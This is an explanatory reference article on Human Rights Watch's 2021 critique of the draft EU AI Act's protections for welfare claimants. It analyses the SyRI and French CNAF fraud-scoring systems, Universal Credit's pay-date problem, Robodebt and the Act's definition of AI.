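# Human Rights Watch on the draft EU AI Act and the social safety net (2021)

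## The 2021 report and the draft law it criticised

*How the EU's Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* is a 28-page report that Human Rights Watch, an international human rights organisation, published on 10 November 2021. It criticises the draft EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had put the draft forward in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had yet to amend it and vote on it. The report is addressed to the Parliament and argues that the draft would not protect people who depend on welfare benefits or public job services from the software that governments use to check, pay and score them.

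The report contains sixteen questions and answers. The early ones describe welfare automation in Europe, the middle ones go through the draft Act, and the last three set out amendments. Amos Toh, senior researcher on AI and human rights at Human Rights Watch, was the organisation's spokesman on the report. In its press release, he criticised the draft for leaving people exposed to algorithms that wrongly take away their benefits and for not ending the profiling of people in poverty.

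Human Rights Watch was working on the law before a draft existed. In January 2021, it joined more than sixty other groups in a letter to the Commission that raised the automation of social security, according to its *EU Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence to Protect Rights*. In October 2023, it and two digital rights groups, La Quadrature du Net and EDRi, sent lawmakers a proposal for a stronger ban on social scoring, according to its *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023).

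The cases come from Ireland, France, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and the United Kingdom. Britain had already left the EU, but Human Rights Watch included it because Universal Credit, the British benefits system, was one of the most ambitious attempts anywhere to automate a public service, and because British firms that sell software into the EU would have to follow the new law. Australia's Robodebt, a scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their income, is not one of the cases and is named only in a footnote, in the title of an article about France. This reference report uses Robodebt later as an added test of the law because it ran on simple arithmetic, which makes it a good case for testing how far a law about AI reaches.

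### The right to social security

Human Rights Watch started from the premise that people have a right to benefits, relying mainly on two legal texts. Article 34 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "recognises and respects the entitlement to social security benefits and social services", for instance when people lose their jobs, and adds a right to social and housing assistance for those who lack the means for a decent existence. Article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty that every EU member state has ratified, recognises everyone's right to social security, including social insurance.

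Human Rights Watch noted that the treaty duty may be the broader of the two. The UN committee that monitors the covenant holds that a state violates the right when it fails to take "sufficient and appropriate action" to protect people's access to benefits, and Human Rights Watch gave passing weak regulations as an example of such a failure. The committee also warns against deliberate steps backward that deprive people of benefits on irrational or discriminatory grounds, such as where they live. On this reading, a government can break its obligations even when its software works correctly, if it uses that software to take away support people are entitled to.

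The draft Act, by contrast, was based mainly on the EU's power to make rules for the internal market, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains. Its high-risk rules were modelled on product safety law. But a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) describes claimants as "typically dependent on those benefits and services" and in a vulnerable position towards the authorities, and it names the right to social protection among the rights at stake. Human Rights Watch and the Commission agreed that welfare software could do serious harm, but disagreed about what would prevent it.

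### Three stages of automation

Human Rights Watch found governments automating decisions at three stages of a claim: checking the claimant's identity, working out whether and how much to pay, and looking for fraud.

Identity checks are the first stage, and they can exclude people before anyone has looked at their claim. Britain's online identity service, GOV.UK Verify, relied on private companies that compared people's documents with credit histories and with passport and driving licence records. Many people who need benefits have few such records. In 2019 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that only 38 percent of people who applied for Universal Credit managed to verify their identity through the service. Ireland's facial recognition checks for its Public Services Card are also part of this stage.

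The clearest example of a failure in calculating payments came from France. In January 2021 its family benefits agency, the CAF, updated its software to recalculate a housing allowance every three months from the recipient's income over the previous twelve. By June the agency had admitted that recent changes to the system had caused delays and errors for 1 to 2 percent of about six million recipients, or 60,000 to 120,000 people. One of them, the journalist Lucie Inland, received an automated notice of a €542 debt, to be deducted from her benefits at €60 a month. A caseworker told her that it was a software error, and the CAF cancelled the debt. A woman in Poitiers had an account showing that she owed €1,400. Her caseworker also recognised the error but could not correct it in the system. The woman borrowed from friends and cut back on food.

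At the fraud stage, some agencies give people a risk score that predicts how likely they are to cheat. The Dutch system SyRI was the best-known case. Employment services in Austria and Poland scored job seekers on their chances of finding work and used the score to decide how much help each person got, a use that fits none of the three stages.

### Four tiers of risk

The draft Act sorted AI systems by risk and set different rules for each level. Human Rights Watch counted four levels, as did *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mazzini, 2021), a Commission official's presentation of the draft. The draft's explanatory memorandum has three, because it treats "low or minimal" risk as one level. "Limited risk" was the Commission's label for systems subject only to a transparency duty, and the articles do not use it. This makes no legal difference, because Article 52 sets out that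 duty separately.

| Tier | Effect under the draft Act | Welfare example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk (Article 5) | A ban | An authority that rates people's trustworthiness and cuts their benefits over conduct in an unrelated part of their lives |
| High risk (Articles 6 and 7, Annex III) | Permission, subject to safeguards and an assessment before launch | The French program that calculates housing allowance |
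| Limited risk (Article 52) | A duty to tell people about the AI | A chatbot that answers claimants' questions |
| Minimal risk | No new duties | None among the report's cases |

The first and third examples are illustrations and do not come from the report. For the limited tier, Human Rights Watch described advertising displays that change with the viewer's age or sex, which have little to do with welfare. For the banned tier, it could not name a welfare system that the draft clearly banned, and said it was unclear whether the wording would cover SyRI or the Austrian job-seeker scores. The minimal tier includes spam filters and video games. According to the European Commission's press release on the draft, *Europe fit for the Digital Age*, the vast majority of AI systems fall in this tier.

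The tiers can overlap, as Mazzini noted on the same slide. A chatbot that also decided a claimant's eligibility would have to meet the high-risk rules as well as the duty to identify itself as a machine.

Most welfare systems would have fallen in the high-risk tier. Annex III, the draft's list of high-risk uses, covered systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for public assistance, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" it. Such a system could go into service once it met requirements that included risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's draft let providers of welfare systems without biometric functions assess compliance themselves, with no outside body involved.

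### Providers and deployers

Under the draft, an agency's duties depended heavily on how it had acquired its software. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, such as a benefits agency. The draft called the deployer a "user", which can mislead because the claimant whose payment the system determines is not a user in this sense and had no role under the draft.

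Nearly all the demanding duties fell on the provider. Human Rights Watch illustrated this with two agencies. An agency that writes its own software to score claimants for fraud is a provider, so it must register the system in a public database and build in ways for staff to override it. An agency that buys a similar tool off the shelf is only a deployer. It need not disclose that it uses the tool and can leave much of the oversight to the seller, even though a claimant whom the tool wrongly flags is no better off.

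The contrast is fair, but it slightly understates what the draft required of deployers. Under the European Commission's text, they had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep any logs they controlled, and suspend use if they had reason to think the system presented a risk. An agency also became a provider if it changed the purpose of a system it had bought or modified it substantially, and an agency that ordered custom-made software to run under its own name was a provider from the start. But an agency that simply bought a finished product had no duty under the draft to consider how it would affect claimants before using it, even though the agency knows its claimants and is responsible for its decisions.

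### The central argument

The draft Act's most specific measure against discrimination was Article 10, which required providers to examine the data behind a high-risk system "in view of possible biases" and to look for gaps and shortcomings. Human Rights Watch argued that these checks, which it did not oppose, cannot prevent harm that comes from a system's purpose.

Suppose a ministry cuts an employment office's training places from 1,000 to 800, and the office brings in software to rank job seekers by their prospects. If the software learned from old records in which employers passed over mothers, it may rank mothers too low. A bias check can find that error, and the provider can correct it. The 800 places then go to a somewhat different set of people, but 200 people still go without. If the office bought the software to make the cut workable, better data helps it do that.

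Austria was the organisation's real example. It quoted *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), in which Doris Allhutter and colleagues found that the employment service first wanted its algorithm in order to serve more job seekers on a stagnating budget, and that the responsible ministry later saw it as "a means for budget cuts". Human Rights Watch added that a score makes such cuts seem objective. A refusal appears to be based on the person's prospects, when it is partly based on how much the state has decided to spend. The French errors also show that a mistake in a software update can put tens of thousands of people in difficulty even when there is no biased data for a check to find.

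Human Rights Watch wanted agencies to carry out a human rights impact assessment before they bought or deployed a high-risk system. Agencies would examine whether automation was likely to lower benefits overall, whether the reduction would fall hardest on people who were already badly off, and whether new online steps would exclude claimants with poor digital skills. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, saw austerity as the central issue. *Artificial intelligence* (2021), EDRi's endorsement of the report, includes the phrase "a tool of austerity" in its headline.

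The European Commission's draft went well beyond data checks, but it tied its requirements to the system's "intended purpose". Providers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, design systems so that a person could override the output, and record in the technical documentation "what the system is designed to optimise for". Testing had to show that the system performed consistently for its intended purpose, and accuracy had to be appropriate to that purpose. Unless the ban in Article 5 applied, a provider could write down that its software existed to reduce spending on job seekers, meet every requirement, and put it into service without anyone having to decide whether that purpose was acceptable.

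A harder objection is that an AI law should not decide which purposes a welfare system may serve. Elected governments set welfare budgets, and a ministry can cut support with a paper form as well as with an algorithm. The draft also stated that high-risk status did not make a system lawful under other laws, so claimants could still rely on the Charter, data protection law and national courts. Human Rights Watch's best reply is that harm is much harder to undo once a system is running. The British government, for example, resisted broader changes to the Universal Credit calculation on the ground that they would be too costly and burdensome. That is a good reason to make agencies examine a system's purpose before launch, but it does not settle whether an AI law should be able to forbid that purpose, which is more a political question than a technical one.

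### How far the cases carry the argument

The report has no section on method and does not explain how Human Rights Watch chose its cases, all of which were already known as failures or controversies. Two of the systems, SyRI and the Polish profiling tool, had been out of use for more than a year. The evidence comes largely from court rulings, journalism, academic studies and the work of campaign groups. Human Rights Watch thanked experts from some of these groups, including epicenter.works, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Fundacja Panoptykon, which had criticised the Austrian, Irish and Polish systems respectively. It also thanked Sarah Chander, who wrote EDRi's endorsement. People on one side of the dispute therefore helped to assemble the cases, though this does not make the cases untrue.

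The report's larger gap is that it does not count the systems that worked. It acknowledges in only one sentence that automation can make administration more efficient. It does not compare error rates before and after automation, or software with caseworkers, who also make mistakes. Even the French figure, which comes from the CAF itself, implies that the changes caused no delay or error for 98 or 99 percent of recipients. Six bad cases cannot show whether welfare automation in Europe does more harm than good.

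But the report mainly examined whether the draft Act would have prevented harms of this kind. A list of failures suits that narrower question, because cases where nothing went wrong do little to test a safeguard. The European Commission reasoned similarly. It described Annex III as a list of systems whose risks had "already materialised" or were likely to do so soon, and its criteria for adding new uses included harm that a use had already caused, as shown by reports or documented allegations.

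The selection of cases matters more for some recommendations than for others. Six failures are enough to show that an agency should examine a system's likely effects before using it, because the examination places fairly little burden on a sound system. Human Rights Watch also asked for a strong presumption against using algorithms to delay or deny access to benefits. That would burden sound systems as well as bad ones, so we would need to know how many sound ones there are to judge whether it is justified.

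Parliament and the Council changed the draft. They published the final Act on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and later amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III.

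## Fraud-risk scoring: the Dutch SyRI system and the ban on social scoring

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system") was a Dutch government tool that linked records from several public bodies to pick out people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. Human Rights Watch used it to show why the draft Act's ban on social scoring might miss the kind of scoring that governments do. The Dutch state kept the scoring model secret, but The Hague District Court described the procedure around it in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that led the government to stop using the system.

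### How SyRI flagged people

Dutch agencies matched records for years before SyRI had a legal basis. In 2005 a project called Waterproof used water consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticised it, investigators moved the matching into a closed environment called the "black box", which ran until 2010. An amendment to the law on work and income benefits, in force from 1 January 2014, authorised SyRI, and a decree of September 2014 set out the detailed rules.

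A project began when two or more public bodies formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI. Municipalities, the national benefit agencies, the tax authority, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could take part. The decree listed 17 categories of data they could supply, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, education funding, past fines and whether a person had to take a civic integration course.

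A foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Software then compared the coded records with a risk model, a set of indicators that each carried more points the less likely it was to occur. Only a total above a fixed cut-off produced a "potential hit". The foundation decoded the hits and passed them to analysts at the inspectorate, who removed false positives and decided who deserved investigation. The minister then sent a risk report on each of those people to the agencies that needed it.

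The government gave only a few examples of indicators. One was a pair of benefit recipients who lived together but were registered at different addresses. Another was a person who had several lock-up garages and registered multiple vehicles within a short time.

The court said the legislation let an agency use a risk report for two years and required it to tell the minister the results within 20 months of the project's start, though elsewhere the judgment gives 20 months as the limit on use. Police and prosecutors could also ask for the report. An agency could not impose a sanction based on the report alone, but nobody had to tell the person that the report existed. People could ask to see their entry in a register, but this helped only those who already suspected they had one.

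From 2015, the government launched five SyRI projects, including two in Rotterdam, one in Capelle aan den IJssel and one in Haarlem. At the hearing, the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

### The ruling of February 2020

A coalition including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the group Privacy First sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined the suit. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

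The Hague District Court accepted much of the state's case. It held that fraud erodes the solidarity on which social security rests, and that the state should use new technology to combat it. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest these figures. They argued that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court held that the state did not have to prove effectiveness in advance. It also held that risk profiles do not in themselves violate the Convention.

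The court ruled against the SyRI legislation because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The state described the model as a simple decision tree but refused to disclose it, arguing that people would adjust their conduct if they knew the indicators. As a result, the court could not check the description, and people could not defend themselves against a risk report. The court also objected to the amount of data, finding it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". Each agency judged only whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combination beforehand.

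The court found a risk that SyRI's model would make links based on bias, such as bias against people with a low income or an immigration background, but it did not find that SyRI discriminated. It also found that secrecy prevented anyone from judging whether the safeguards removed that risk.

The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts significant decisions made without human involvement. It also did not decide whether the SyRI legislation was clear enough to count as a legal basis, or whether the legislation broke other specific GDPR rules. The court refused to order the state to publish the risk models, and it left in force the general provision that lets agencies share data to fight fraud.

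Two months later, according to Human Rights Watch, the government halted SyRI and announced that it would not appeal. The organization warned that a bill then before parliament could revive risk scoring. A new system with a published model, less data and an independent check might well pass the court's test, so the ruling supports strict conditions on fraud scoring more than it supports a ban.

### What the draft banned and what Human Rights Watch wanted

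The draft Act barred public authorities from scoring people's "trustworthiness" over a "certain period of time" if the score led to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. Human Rights Watch thought this wording was originally aimed at general-purpose scores, where a single number determines whether someone can board a plane, get a loan or take a job. SyRI was much narrower, and a government could have argued that a fraud-risk score did not measure a person's general trustworthiness. The draft did not make clear whether the ban covered such scores, although a wrongly flagged person suffers the same harm from either kind.

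Human Rights Watch asked the EU to ban any behavioural scoring that "unduly restricts or has a negative impact on human rights", whether by public authorities or private companies. Its two examples were systems that predict fraud from records of people's past behaviour and scores that serve as a pretext for regressive cuts to social security. It also proposed a presumption against using algorithms to delay or deny benefits, which would have covered systems that involve no scoring.

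This wording is also vague. Almost any score that leads to a refusal negatively affects someone's access to social security, even when the refusal is correct, and "unduly" does not clearly apply to that part of the sentence. A court would still have had to decide which effects were justified.

The October 2023 proposal by Human Rights Watch, La Quadrature du Net and EDRi was broader. It called for a ban on social scoring by AI "in all circumstances", including the development of such systems. The groups argued that the harm comes from mass data collection and discriminatory profiling, which procedural safeguards cannot fix. But they proposed to leave credit scoring in the high-risk tier, noting that it uses information "plausibly connected to a person's finances". This exception is hard to reconcile with a ban in all circumstances, because a benefits agency can say the same of a claimant's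 income records. It is close to the test in the final Act, which depends on whether the data are relevant to the purpose.

### The French algorithm

The proposal's main example of a system in operation was the algorithm used by the CNAF, the French national family benefits fund, which oversees 101 local funds known as CAFs. The algorithm scores the risk that each recipient supposedly poses to the benefits system, and the CAFs use the scores to choose whom to investigate. The three groups said that the algorithm draws on the hundreds of data points that the CAF holds about each claimant, and La Quadrature du Net called it "a policy of institutional harassment". The algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people each month, according to *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement by the Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union that is one of the groups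 now challenging the algorithm in court.

Fifteen organisations, including Amnesty International France, brought that challenge before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on 15 October 2024. La Quadrature du Net, the lead claimant, argues that the system directly discriminates on grounds of sex because it targets single-parent families. The claimants also allege indirect discrimination, disproportionate use of personal data and a breach of the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, the question that the Dutch court had avoided.

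In December 2025 they gave the court an internal CNAF study from that year. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the study acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects. By then the CNAF had prepared a new model, which it began using in January 2026, and it published the source code on 15 January. The change may not end the dispute, because the study covered both models, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out in later observations to the court.

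Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, bringing the total to 25. They want the Conseil d'État to refer it to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer would apply across the EU. According to La Quadrature du Net, the organisations expected a public hearing in the spring. The court had not ruled when they filed further observations in February 2026. In November 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate case against the protocols under which CAFs exchange information with the police and check benefit claimants when the police ask them to.

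### Article 5(1)(c), condition by condition

The final Act kept the structure of the draft's ban but widened it in two ways.

| Element | Draft Act | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must not do it | Public authorities | Anyone, public or private |
| Subject of the score | "Trustworthiness" | Any evaluation or classification of people based on social behaviour or personal characteristics |
| Period | "A certain period of time" | The same |
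| Result | Worse treatment in an unrelated context, or treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate | The same |

Lawmakers dropped the word "trustworthiness", which removed the best argument that a single-purpose score falls outside the ban. They also extended the ban to private actors, which was one of Human Rights Watch's requests, but kept the phrase about a period of time, which the organisation had criticised as vague. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how it interprets each condition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

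The ban on social scoring applies only if someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Whether software that follows human-written rules counts as AI is a separate question that matters most for Robodebt.

The system must also evaluate or classify people over a certain period, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics. The European Commission reads this broadly, so a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes paying debts and dealing with public authorities, and personal characteristics include income, address and household members. The time condition excludes a one-off rating based on data from one very specific context.

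The score must then lead to "detrimental or unfavourable treatment", or be capable of doing so. For welfare this is the most important part of the guidelines, because the Commission counts singling out a claimant for extra inspections on suspicion of fraud as unfavourable treatment, even if the claimant loses no money. The ban can still apply when humans are involved in the decision, if the AI's output plays a sufficiently important role in it.

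Finally, the treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. Most disputes about welfare scoring are likely to concern this condition, because an ordinary fraud score can easily meet the others.

### Which fraud scores are lawful

The Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that uses AI to estimate the probability of fraud by recipients of household allowances. The practice is unlawful if the system relies on characteristics with no apparent link to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or ethnic origin, an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work. But the agency may use lawfully collected data relevant to allocating the benefit, because checking whether benefits go to the right people is a legitimate aim.

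Two other examples show how broadly the Commission interprets irrelevance. It treats family status and level of education as unjustified indicators of fraud in student housing grants. It also condemns a system, modelled on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority profiles parents by criteria such as low income and dual nationality, stops their benefits and demands repayment. The Commission notes in a footnote to that example that a Dutch court had ruled SyRI unlawful, but it does not say whether Article 5 would have banned SyRI.

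These examples do not draw a sharp line. Low income and family status often entitle someone to a benefit, so an agency must hold this information. The guidelines suggest that the agency is sometimes barred from also treating it as a sign of dishonesty, but they leave that to be assessed case by case.

Article 5(1)(d) may also cover some fraud-risk scoring. It prohibits AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Commission applies this ban to a tax authority that uses double nationality, place of birth and number of children to look for criminal tax offences, but not to predictions of administrative offences. The same benefit-fraud score could therefore fall under the ban in a country that treats the fraud as a crime, but not in one that treats it as an administrative matter.

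### The test applied to SyRI and the French system

If SyRI counted as AI, it would probably have met the earlier conditions. It classified people by their total points, and a high total could lead to an investigation. The decree allowed it to use data on people's personal circumstances and their record of complying with the law. The inspectorate's analysts reviewed every hit, but saw only the people the software had selected.

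It is harder to say whether the data came from unrelated contexts, because nobody outside the government knew which indicators a project used. Housing and tax records are plainly relevant to some kinds of benefit fraud, but it is much less obvious why a duty to take a civic integration course would be. Under the Commission's reading, secrecy would have weakened the state's case, because an authority must be able to show inspectors that its data are relevant and that the resulting treatment is justified.

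The state's best defence would have been that a statute listed the permitted data. The guidelines favour scoring that follows a law specifying which data are relevant, but that law must itself comply with EU law. The SyRI legislation would have been a weak defence because the Dutch court found it in breach of the Convention. A narrower statute might have worked, which shows a limit of Article 5(1)(c). Whether the ban covers fraud scoring depends so heavily on whether the practice is lawful under other rules that the ban may add little to what privacy and discrimination law already forbid.

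The French system is a closer case. The CAF's records mostly concern income, family and housing, the facts its benefits depend on, so the claim that the data come from an unrelated context looks weak. The argument that the treatment is unjustified is stronger. If the model raises a mother's score because she is a single parent, she faces more checks for a circumstance that is neither misconduct nor evidence of it. The CNAF could answer that single parents' circumstances change more often and so produce more errors, but it would have to show both that this is true and that a check is a proportionate response.

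The Conseil d'État could settle part of this without applying Article 5. If it found unlawful discrimination, the score would be very hard to defend as a lawful evaluation under the Act. The old model also stayed in use for about eleven months after the ban took effect, so the question is not purely historical even though a new model has replaced it.

### Targeted checks or a full ban

CNAF justifies its checks by noting that recipients supply most of the information themselves and make mistakes, deliberate or not. In a 2026 press document, it reported that the CAFs carried out 29.2 million checks in 2025 and detected €508.8 million in fraud, up from €449.2 million in 2024. These totals cover all checks, so they do not measure how much the scoring contributes. CNAF has also created an ethics committee and a charter, which it presents in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme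 d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026).

The main alternative to scoring is to choose people at random. Suppose an agency can carry out 10,000 checks and 2 percent of claimants have a serious overpayment. Random checks would find about 200 of them. If a score raised the success rate to 10 percent, the same number of checks would find 1,000. This is a large gain for the agency, but 9,000 people with correct claims would still be checked, compared with 9,800 under random selection. Those 9,000 would also be concentrated among people with high scores, who might be checked year after year.

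This concentration is the best argument for a ban, and it can also make a model look better than it is. The claimants in the SyRI case pointed out that if an agency searches mainly in poor districts, it will find more irregularities there, which seems to confirm that those districts are the problem. Some of the CNAF's own advisers took random checks seriously as an alternative. In notes of an ethics working group, CNAF (2025) recorded that the Council of Europe had encouraged governments since 2017 to abandon targeting models, and that a debate about random checks would be difficult to avoid.

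The 2023 proposal also argued that a score which benefits one person is necessarily unfavourable to another. But that objection applies to any way of choosing whom to check, including a caseworker's hunch, because it is unfavourable to the people it picks. A better distinction is between evidence about a claim and evidence about a type of person. If someone receives welfare as a single adult and a healthcare allowance as part of a couple, the records conflict and the agency has a specific reason to ask. It has no such reason when someone scores highly for being a single parent on a low income. Banning scores based on the type of person would still let agencies look for conflicting records, and would be clearer than the case-by-case test in Article 5(1)(c).

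Agencies that keep targeting investigations would still need some random checks, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a model finds more fraud or only finds it where they already look. The final Act's ban on social scoring does not require such checks. Fraud scoring that the ban does not cover can still be classed as high-risk, but the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

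## Benefit calculation and identity checks: Universal Credit, Robodebt and the Irish services card

The Act's social scoring ban and high-risk rules apply only to AI systems, so neither covers benefits software that does not legally count as AI. Human Rights Watch read the draft Act as covering software that follows fixed rules to calculate a payment, even though most technical definitions of AI would exclude it. Parliament and the Council later narrowed the Act's definition, and most benefit calculators probably now fall outside it.

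### How Universal Credit counted two pay packets in one month

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. A computer calculates each award every month from the earnings that employers report to the tax authority (*Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors*, Court of Appeal, 2020). At the time of that case, the program subtracted 63 percent of the claimant's earnings from a maximum amount. Claimants with children or a limited capability for work could earn a fixed sum, the work allowance, before any deduction. In 2020 this was £292 a month for those who also received help with housing costs.

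Human Rights Watch described the program as counting wages by calendar month, but it counts them by assessment month, which starts on the date of each claimant's claim. Problems can arise if a woman's assessment month starts on the last day of the calendar month and her employer also pays her that day. When that day is a Sunday, she is paid on the Friday before, which falls in the previous assessment month. That month then contains two pay packets and the next contains none.

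The table uses invented figures for a woman who earns £800 a month and has a maximum award of £950.

| Assessment month | Pay counted | Deduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pay packet | £800 | £320.04 | £629.96 |
| Two pay packets | £1,600 | £824.04 | £125.96 |
| No pay packet | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |

Two months with one pay packet each bring her £1,259.92 in benefit. If both pay packets arrive in the first month and none in the second, she receives £1,075.96, although her work and wages are the same. She never recovers the £183.96 difference, which is 63 percent of one work allowance, because she has no earnings to set the allowance against in the month without pay.

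The Court of Appeal calculated that someone with these dates would have lost the allowance four times in 2018. At that year's rate of £192, the loss comes to about £484, close to the £500 a year that one claimant, Danielle Johnson, told the court she needed for her daughter and the household.

### The Johnson ruling

Johnson, a school dinner lady, and three other single mothers challenged the government in 2018. One of them, Claire Woods, had a combined income from wages and benefits that ranged from £1,281 to £1,978 in sample months. Her award fell as low as £64.91, and she went to food banks. She also turned down a promotion because two larger pay packets in one month would have ended her award for that month. Her sister, whose assessment month began on the 15th, did not have these problems.

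A lower court had held that the regulations already allowed officials to move a payment of wages into the month it belonged to. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that all pay received within the month counted, so that a computer could do the calculation without an official's judgement. It still ruled against the government in June 2020, because no reasonable minister would have refused to correct such a common and predictable fault.

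The government had defended the rule largely on the ground that the system was automated. The system had already cost £1.3 billion and needed about another £1 billion. One official said that a calculator able to adjust assessment months would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds, while another said a fix would cost at least about £7.35 million. Correcting a single case by hand took about an hour and a half. The judges were unconvinced, because paydays that fall on a weekend can be predicted years ahead and the government had amended the regulations many times without "fatally upsetting the computer". *Fatally upsetting the computer*, an article by the legal scholar Jed Meers that takes its title from that phrase, describes the case as a collision between automated processes and the realities of claimants' lives.

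Under rules that took effect on 16 November 2020, officials can split a double payment of monthly wages between two assessment months where this gives a more accurate result, according to Osborne's *UC and 'double payment' of wages*. The ruling also helped a claimant whom the program had assessed at £0 in four months. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, the judge set aside the four decisions, all from 2020, and told the government to make them again.

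The Court of Appeal confined its ruling to people with monthly wages, possibly 85,000 claimants, and said it did not affect the lawfulness of Universal Credit more generally. Human Rights Watch complained more broadly that the program can also overestimate the earnings of people in irregular or low-paid jobs, who often receive several pay packets a month. In October 2021, the same court ruled for the government in the Pantellerisco case, against a woman paid every four weeks.

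### Robodebt: an added test

Robodebt, an Australian debt scheme that Human Rights Watch did not examine, ran from 2015 to 2019. It caused great harm using simple arithmetic that was easy to check.

Australian claimants reported their income every fortnight, and their benefit depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's income totals often covered a whole year. Robodebt spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why, often by finding payslips that were years old. If they could not, the government treated the average as their real income and demanded repayment.

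In an invented example, a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no income. The year's earnings are A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including those in which the person earned nothing. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200, so an income of A$1,000 would reduce it to A$200. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, a total debt of A$5,200, although the person was entitled to the full A$600 each fortnight.

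When the Federal Court of Australia approved a class action settlement in June 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds. In September 2025, the Attorney-General announced that the government had agreed to pay a further A$475 million, which would bring total compensation to A$587 million.

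In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not permit this kind of averaging.

The French housing allowance errors of 2021 occurred because the updated software failed to apply the rules correctly. In Britain, the software followed the regulations exactly, but the regulations were flawed. In Australia, the software divided correctly, but the government had no legal right to treat the result as someone's income. Testing the software against its specification would have caught only the French errors.

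### Which calculators count as AI

The draft Act defined AI as software that used any of a list of techniques and produced outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. The list included machine learning, statistical methods and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" such as expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. The list did not mention ordinary calculators, so Human Rights Watch's reading was plausible but not certain.

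Article 3(1) of the final Act defines an AI system without using a list. The system must operate with some autonomy and must infer from its input "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Under Recital 12, the definition should not cover systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change this definition, but it changes the meaning of "safety component" in Article 3 and adds two definitions of company sizes.

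The European Commission interpreted the definition in its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines exclude basic data processing, meaning software that follows explicit instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling, and very simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts a price by averaging past prices.

On this reading, all three calculators almost certainly fall outside the final Act. People wrote the Universal Credit deductions and the French housing formula, and the software applies them. Robodebt's central step was to calculate an average by division, and the guidelines exclude averaging even when it is used to forecast. Only the French system is in the EU, and Human Rights Watch had used it as an example of a high-risk system. Annex III still lists decisions on public benefits, but that entry does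 not apply to the French calculator if it is not AI.

A program built on hand-written rules may still fall under the Act. Recital 12 says that AI can infer from "encoded knowledge", and the guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. In such a system, doctors write down what they know about symptoms and diseases, and an inference engine works out which conclusions follow for a particular patient. A benefits agency could build something similar by entering several hundred eligibility rules and letting an engine find and combine those that fit a claimant. That program might count as AI, while one that ran through the same rules in a fixed order might not, even if both always gave the same answer. If officials chose SyRI's indicators and points by hand, it too might not count as AI, in which case the ban on social scoring would not apply to it.

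### The case for a narrower definition

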